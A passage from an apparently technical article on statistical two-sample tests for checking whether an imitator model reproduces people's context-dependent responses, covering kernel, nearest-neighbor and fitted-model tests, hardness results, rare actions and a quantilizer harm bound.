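A tester could try to avoid this term by pairing each response with its context and running an ordinary kernel test on the (context, response) pairs. If the imitator responds in the same contexts as people, the pairs have the same distribution exactly when the imitator matches people. The usual kernel for pairs multiplies the similarity of the contexts by the similarity of the responses, so comparisons between responses from similar contexts count most.

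But when many numbers describe a context, no two contexts are especially similar. If a context consists of 2,000 independent numbers from a normal distribution, the distances between contexts typically differ from their average by only about 1.6%. The bandwidth is commonly set to a typical distance, which gives almost every pair of contexts a similarity of about 0.37. Multiplying every comparison by the same 0.37 doesn't affect the test, so the test compares only the overall mix of responses.

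Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the number of coordinates grows, the squared MMD between the pairs approaches a constant times the squared MMD between the overall response distributions. The earlier simulator that swapped terse and chatty users between two kinds of coding conversation would pass such a test if the contexts had enough coordinates unrelated to the task.

### Neighbors in place of repeats

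Chatterjee and colleagues fill in the missing term with responses from nearby contexts. They describe each context by a list of numbers, find its K nearest neighbors in the data, and use each neighbor's human and imitator responses as A2 and B2.

If the imitator matches people, the average of the four terms is still zero, even when the neighbors are nothing like the original context. The human and imitator responses in the original context then have the same distribution, so they are equally similar, on average, to any response from a neighbor. Poorly matched neighbors therefore don't cause false rejections, but they can make the test miss real differences between the imitator and people.

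The method worked well in one of their experiments, where the contexts were very simple. They trained a neural network to distinguish birds from cats in small photographs, then tested its calibration on 1,000 images at a time. The context was just the network's predicted probability, so every image had close neighbors. The test rejected the network in all 100 trials. After the researchers corrected the network's probabilities, the test rejected it in 5% to 8% of trials, close to the 5% expected by chance. But because each photograph was reduced to one predicted probability, the test checked only calibration and couldn't detect grouping loss.

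Other tests use more of the data for each context. *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) weights every response, giving less weight to those whose contexts are farther from the one under study. It assumes that the probability densities change smoothly with the context. Averaging across contexts adds a bias, and once contexts have four or more coordinates, no permitted choice of bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights shrink with distance, makes this bias negligible.

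In *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026) use regression to estimate how the average response changes with the context, because data rarely contain many outcomes for the same context. They assume that the average of every test function in the kernel's class varies smoothly with the context. They also rank several measures by how much each smooths over contexts. The test on pairs smooths more than ECMMD does, which also explains why it misses differences between contexts.

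### Fitted models in place of repeats

Jin and colleagues avoid measuring distances between contexts. They train one generative model on people's responses and another on the imitator's, then use each model to produce a new response in every context. If A and B are the observed human and imitator responses, and Â and B̂ are the new ones, the score for the context is

S = k(A,Â) + k(B,B̂) − k(A,B̂) − k(B,Â).

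They split the data into two halves, train the models on one and compute the scores on the other, then swap. Without the split, a model could memorize the responses in its training data, so Â would resemble A and B̂ would resemble B even if people and the imitator behaved alike.

In each half, they add up the scores and divide the total by the product of the scores' standard deviation and the square root of the number of scores, then average the two results. If the imitator matches people, this average approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/2, so the test rejects at the 5% level when the average exceeds about 1.16.

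Poor models don't bias this test toward rejection. If the imitator matches people, k(A,Â) and k(B,Â) have the same average, as do k(B,B̂) and k(A,B̂), so the four terms cancel on average whatever the fitted models have learned. The theory requires only that the models be consistent, meaning their errors shrink to zero as the data grow, no matter how slowly. Under the same condition, the test will detect any fixed difference with enough data. Jin and colleagues don't prove that any particular neural network meets this condition when contexts have many coordinates.

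However, the model fitted to people's responses is a second imitator. If it has learned the same wrong probabilities as the first, Â and B̂ have the same distribution, and the terms cancel even though the first imitator is wrong. The test can therefore detect only errors that the second imitator doesn't share. A tester who can sample the original imitator freely could use those samples for B̂, but would still have to fit the model of people's responses.

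The test also needs a lot of data to find small differences. If the MMD in each context is half as large, the test needs about 16 times as many contexts to detect the difference. An ordinary kernel test on pairs needs about four times as many, but works only when contexts have few coordinates.

### Results on simulated data and photographs

In the first simulation, each context was a list of 1 to 2,000 random numbers. One source responded with the sum of the first two numbers, or the only number if there was just one, plus noise. The other source did the same but sometimes reversed the sign of the sum. This left the overall mix of responses unchanged, so a test could detect the difference only by using the contexts.

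The table shows how often each test detected a 40% reversal rate with 800 contexts and a 5% error level. "Kernel smoothing" is a later version of Yan and Zhang's test, and "kernel regression" is one of Moskvichev and colleagues' tests.

| Numbers per context | Fitted models | Nearest neighbors | Kernel smoothing | Kernel regression | Ordinary test on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4% | 100% | 84.0% | 100% | 99.8% |
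| 10 | 71.0% | 99.0% | 0.4% | 100% | 28.4% |
| 200 | 89.6% | 19.8% | 0% | 39.6% | 4.6% |
| 2,000 | 21.8% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.2% | 6.6% |

Fitted models did worst with one number per context and best with 200 or more. With 2,000 numbers and an 80% reversal rate, they detected the difference 80.6% of the time, while no other test exceeded 21.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tests in the last three columns, because each used only one source's response in each context.

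The simulation also favors fitted models because only two of the 2,000 numbers affect the response. A model can learn to ignore the other 1,998, but they still contribute to the distance between contexts. A second simulation used 200 numbers per context and responses with up to 21 parts, each depending on a different number. With 21 parts and an 80% reversal rate, fitted models detected the difference 63.8% of the time. The ordinary test on pairs did almost as well this time, at 60.6%, because more of the numbers affected the response.

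The real-data example has the same structure as a check of an imitator. Jin and colleagues took 16,425 photographs of people aged 20 to 59 and used an existing neural network to reduce each one to 512 numbers. They trained a generative model on 500 to 3,000 of the photographs to guess a person's age, giving a different guess each time. For each remaining photograph, they paired the true age with one guess from the model.

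The researchers ran the test 500 times, on 800 photographs at a time. To vary the difficulty, they also replaced some of the true ages with further guesses from the model. When at least a quarter of the ages were true, the test with fitted models detected the difference much more often than the nearest-neighbor test. When every age was a guess, so there was no difference to detect, both tests rejected in about 5% of runs. The researchers tried the nearest-neighbor test with 5 to 100 neighbors, and its results depended on the number they chose.

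The test rejected a model trained on 3,000 photographs less often than one trained on 500, as expected, since a more accurate model is harder to tell from the truth. It also rejected one type of generative model more often than another trained on the same photographs. These comparisons help in choosing between imitators, but a low rejection rate with 800 photographs doesn't show how large the remaining errors are.

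### When the two sources face different contexts

Sometimes a tester can't run the imitator in the contexts that people faced. For example, the tester may have only a log of conversations between simulated users and a chatbot. The people and the imitator then respond to different contexts, and a difference in their responses could come from the contexts alone.

One solution is to give more weight to responses from contexts that are rarer in one source than in the other. In *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Lei (2020) train classifiers to estimate how much more likely one source is than the other to produce a given context, and how much more likely it is to give a particular response in that context. They score each response by the second estimate, then rank a response from one source among many from the other. If the two sources respond alike,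 every rank is about equally likely after weighting for the difference in contexts.

This test doesn't assume smooth densities, but both sources must be able to reach the same contexts. When the contexts have different distributions, whether the p-value is valid also depends on how accurate the classifiers are. In *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the ratios are hard to estimate in regions that one source visits often and the other rarely.

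Gao and colleagues instead fit a generative model to each source, run it in the other source's contexts, and compare the generated responses with the observed ones. They also need the two sources' contexts to overlap and each model's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so the error must more than halve when the amount of data grows 16-fold. This is stricter than the consistency that Jin and colleagues require.

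### The hardness theorem

All of these tests need assumptions or accurate models. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that this is unavoidable when the tester has two independent samples, each with its own contexts, and the contexts vary continuously. If a test rejects at most 5% of the time whenever the two sources respond alike, however their shared distribution varies with the context, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time when they differ, whatever the difference is, so it is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

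Suppose 1,000 human responses are all yes, 1,000 imitator responses are all no, and no context occurs twice. People and the imitator might behave differently, or they might both follow the same rule, which gives yes in every context in the human sample and no in every context in the imitator's. Such a rule always exists because contexts can differ in arbitrarily fine detail. A test that must allow for every possible rule therefore can't treat the difference between the samples as evidence that people and the imitator behave differently.

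Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, show that the cause is the lack of repeated contexts, so the problem also affects text, which isn't continuous. Their theorem is about whether two variables are independent given a third. It applies here if the variables are the source of a response (human or imitator), the response and the context. For n responses and any whole number J of at least n(n − 1), the power of a valid test is at most

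αρ + (1 − ρ) + n(n − 1)/J,

where α is the error level and ρ is the probability that J randomly drawn contexts are all different.

For example, a dialogue with 100 equally likely options per turn has 10^18 possible histories after nine turns. With 1,000 responses, J = 100 million and α = 5%, ρ is about 99.5%, and the power is at most about 6.5%.

Kim, Neykov and colleagues get around this by assuming smoothness, so that nearby contexts can serve as what they call "approximate replicates". They sort contexts into bins and shuffle the responses within each bin to see how large a difference chance would produce. The bins must get narrower as the data grow, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect differences between contexts in the same bin, which would cause false alarms. Under their main smoothness conditions, 16 times as much data requires bins less than half as wide.

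### Why a known imitator can still be refuted

The hardness theorem doesn't apply when the tester can run the imitator in the contexts that people faced. In the example with 1,000 yeses and 1,000 noes, people and the imitator would now have answered differently in each of the same 1,000 contexts. A shared rule that varies sharply with the context can't explain this. If people and the imitator followed the same rule, and it gave either answer half the time, the chance of this pattern would be one in 4^1,000.

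The tester also no longer has to allow for every possible shared distribution, because if the imitator is right, p equals m, and the tester can sample m. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore calibrate their test by redrawing the responses from the imitator, as in the earlier p-value for test functions. The false-alarm rate is then at most 5% for any sample size, with no smoothness assumption.

A test that rarely raises false alarms can still miss errors. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows this for tests of calibration, where the predictor is known and the context is its prediction. The paper considers predictors with a calibration error of at least 0.1, whose errors may vary in any continuous way with the prediction. For any sample size and any test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test misses some of these predictors at least 95% of the time, or arbitrarily close to that. This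 happens because the errors can alternate between positive and negative over ranges of predictions so narrow that they cancel within any group the sample is large enough to check.

This is compatible with Chatterjee and colleagues' proof that their test eventually detects any fixed mismatch between distributions, because the sample size the test needs depends on how quickly the mismatch varies with the context. For any given amount of data, some mismatches vary too quickly to detect.

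Smoothness limits how much data the tester needs. If the calibration error can't change faster than a fixed rate, detecting an error half as large takes about 6 times as much data with two possible outcomes and about 90 times as much with ten.

### Rare actions

To apply ECMMD to one rare action, the tester can use a kernel that is 1 if both responses are that action and 0 otherwise. In a given context, k(A1,A2) averages p², k(B1,B2) averages m², and each of the two cross terms, which are subtracted, averages pm. The total is p² − 2pm + m² = (p − m)², so ECMMD² is the average squared error that two responses per context would measure.

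Each context has only one human response, so the result depends on what replaces a second. In the table, x′ is a neighboring context, and p̂ is the probability that a fitted model of people assigns to the action.

| Source of the second human response | What the test averages over contexts |
|---|---|
| Another person in the same context | (p − m)² |
| A person in a neighboring context | [p(a\|x) − m(a\|x)] × [p(a\|x′) − m(a\|x′)] |
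| A fitted model | (p − m)(p̂ − m) |

The first quantity is zero only if the imitator is right about the action in almost every context, whereas the other two can be zero or negative even when the imitator is wrong.

In the earlier example, people take an action 2% of the time in half of the contexts and never in the rest, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time in every context. The imitator's average squared error is 0.0001. The neighbor method also gives 0.0001 if neighbors are always of the same kind, but it gives 0.00005 if they match 75% of the time and zero if they match half the time.

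Reliable neighbors can be more useful than a single repeat because each context can have many of them. Ten neighbors for each of 100,000 contexts give at least 500,000 different pairs. The error of 0.0001 is then at least seven standard deviations from zero, compared with about three when two people respond to each context.

### When one word changes what people do

Similar contexts are unreliable stand-ins for repeats when a small difference between them has a large effect on people's choices. Suppose a chatbot asks some users, "Shall I delete the copy in your downloads folder?" and others, "Shall I delete the only copy in your downloads folder?" People agree 2% of the time to the first question and never to the second, while the imitator agrees 1% of the time to both.

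An embedding of these conversations would probably put the two questions close together, since they differ by one word. If each context's neighbors include equal numbers of both kinds, the positive and negative products cancel and the imitator passes, even though K is infinite for users asked about their only copy. If the nearest neighbor is always the other version of the same conversation, the average is −0.0001. Chatterjee and colleagues' test could detect this because it also rejects for large negative values, but a test that rejects only for large positive values could not.

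More data won't help much if the new conversations include both versions equally often. The tester needs a similarity measure that separates the two versions, which requires knowing that the word "only" matters. Choosing a good test function requires the same knowledge.

A fitted model could learn from the data that the word matters. If p̂ is 2% for the first question and zero for the second, the average of (p − m)(p̂ − m) is 0.0001, just as with a real second person. If the model has not learned this and predicts 1% for both, the average is zero.

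For rare actions, the test is also much more likely to detect an error if the tester uses the fitted model's probabilities instead of only sampling from it. Suppose the model has learned the correct rates. With 100,000 contexts and one sample of each kind per context, the scores S add up to 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the test would usually miss the error. If the tester replaces both new responses and the imitator's observed response with their probabilities, the total is still 10 on average, but its standard deviation falls to about 0.3.

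### Rare actions in a general-purpose kernel

A tester who doesn't know which action to watch has to use a kernel that covers all of them. With the same-or-different kernel, ECMMD² is the average over contexts of

Σ_a [p(a|x) − m(a|x)]²,

which gives little weight to errors on rare actions. Suppose people answer "yes" and "sure" equally often, and the imitator says "yes" 55% of the time and "sure" 45%. This harmless error contributes 0.005. If the imitator instead takes 1% of its probability from a common reply and gives it to one that nobody would give, the error contributes only 0.0002. But K is 1.1 in the first case and infinite in the second.

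Kernels based on embeddings can reduce the error's contribution further. If the similarity between "Yes, archive it" and "Yes, delete it" is 0.9, wrongly moving 1% of the probability from the first reply to the second contributes 0.0001 × (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9), or 0.00002. The similarity is high because the replies are worded alike, although the second one destroys the file.

Despite this, a small ECMMD would give a quantilizer a useful guarantee. Consider the one-action kernel again, and suppose that only this action causes harm, with a cost between 0 and 1 that may depend on the context in any way. The average gap between m and p is at most ECMMD, so

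average cost under Q ≤ (average human cost + ECMMD) / θ.

Unlike a bound from a list of test functions, this bound doesn't require the tester to guess in which contexts the action is harmful. But it requires a very small ECMMD. With θ = 0.01, limiting the added harm to 0.1 takes an ECMMD of 0.001, or an ECMMD² of one in a million. For an action with a 1% probability, measuring ECMMD² with a standard error that small takes about 100 million pairs of human responses.
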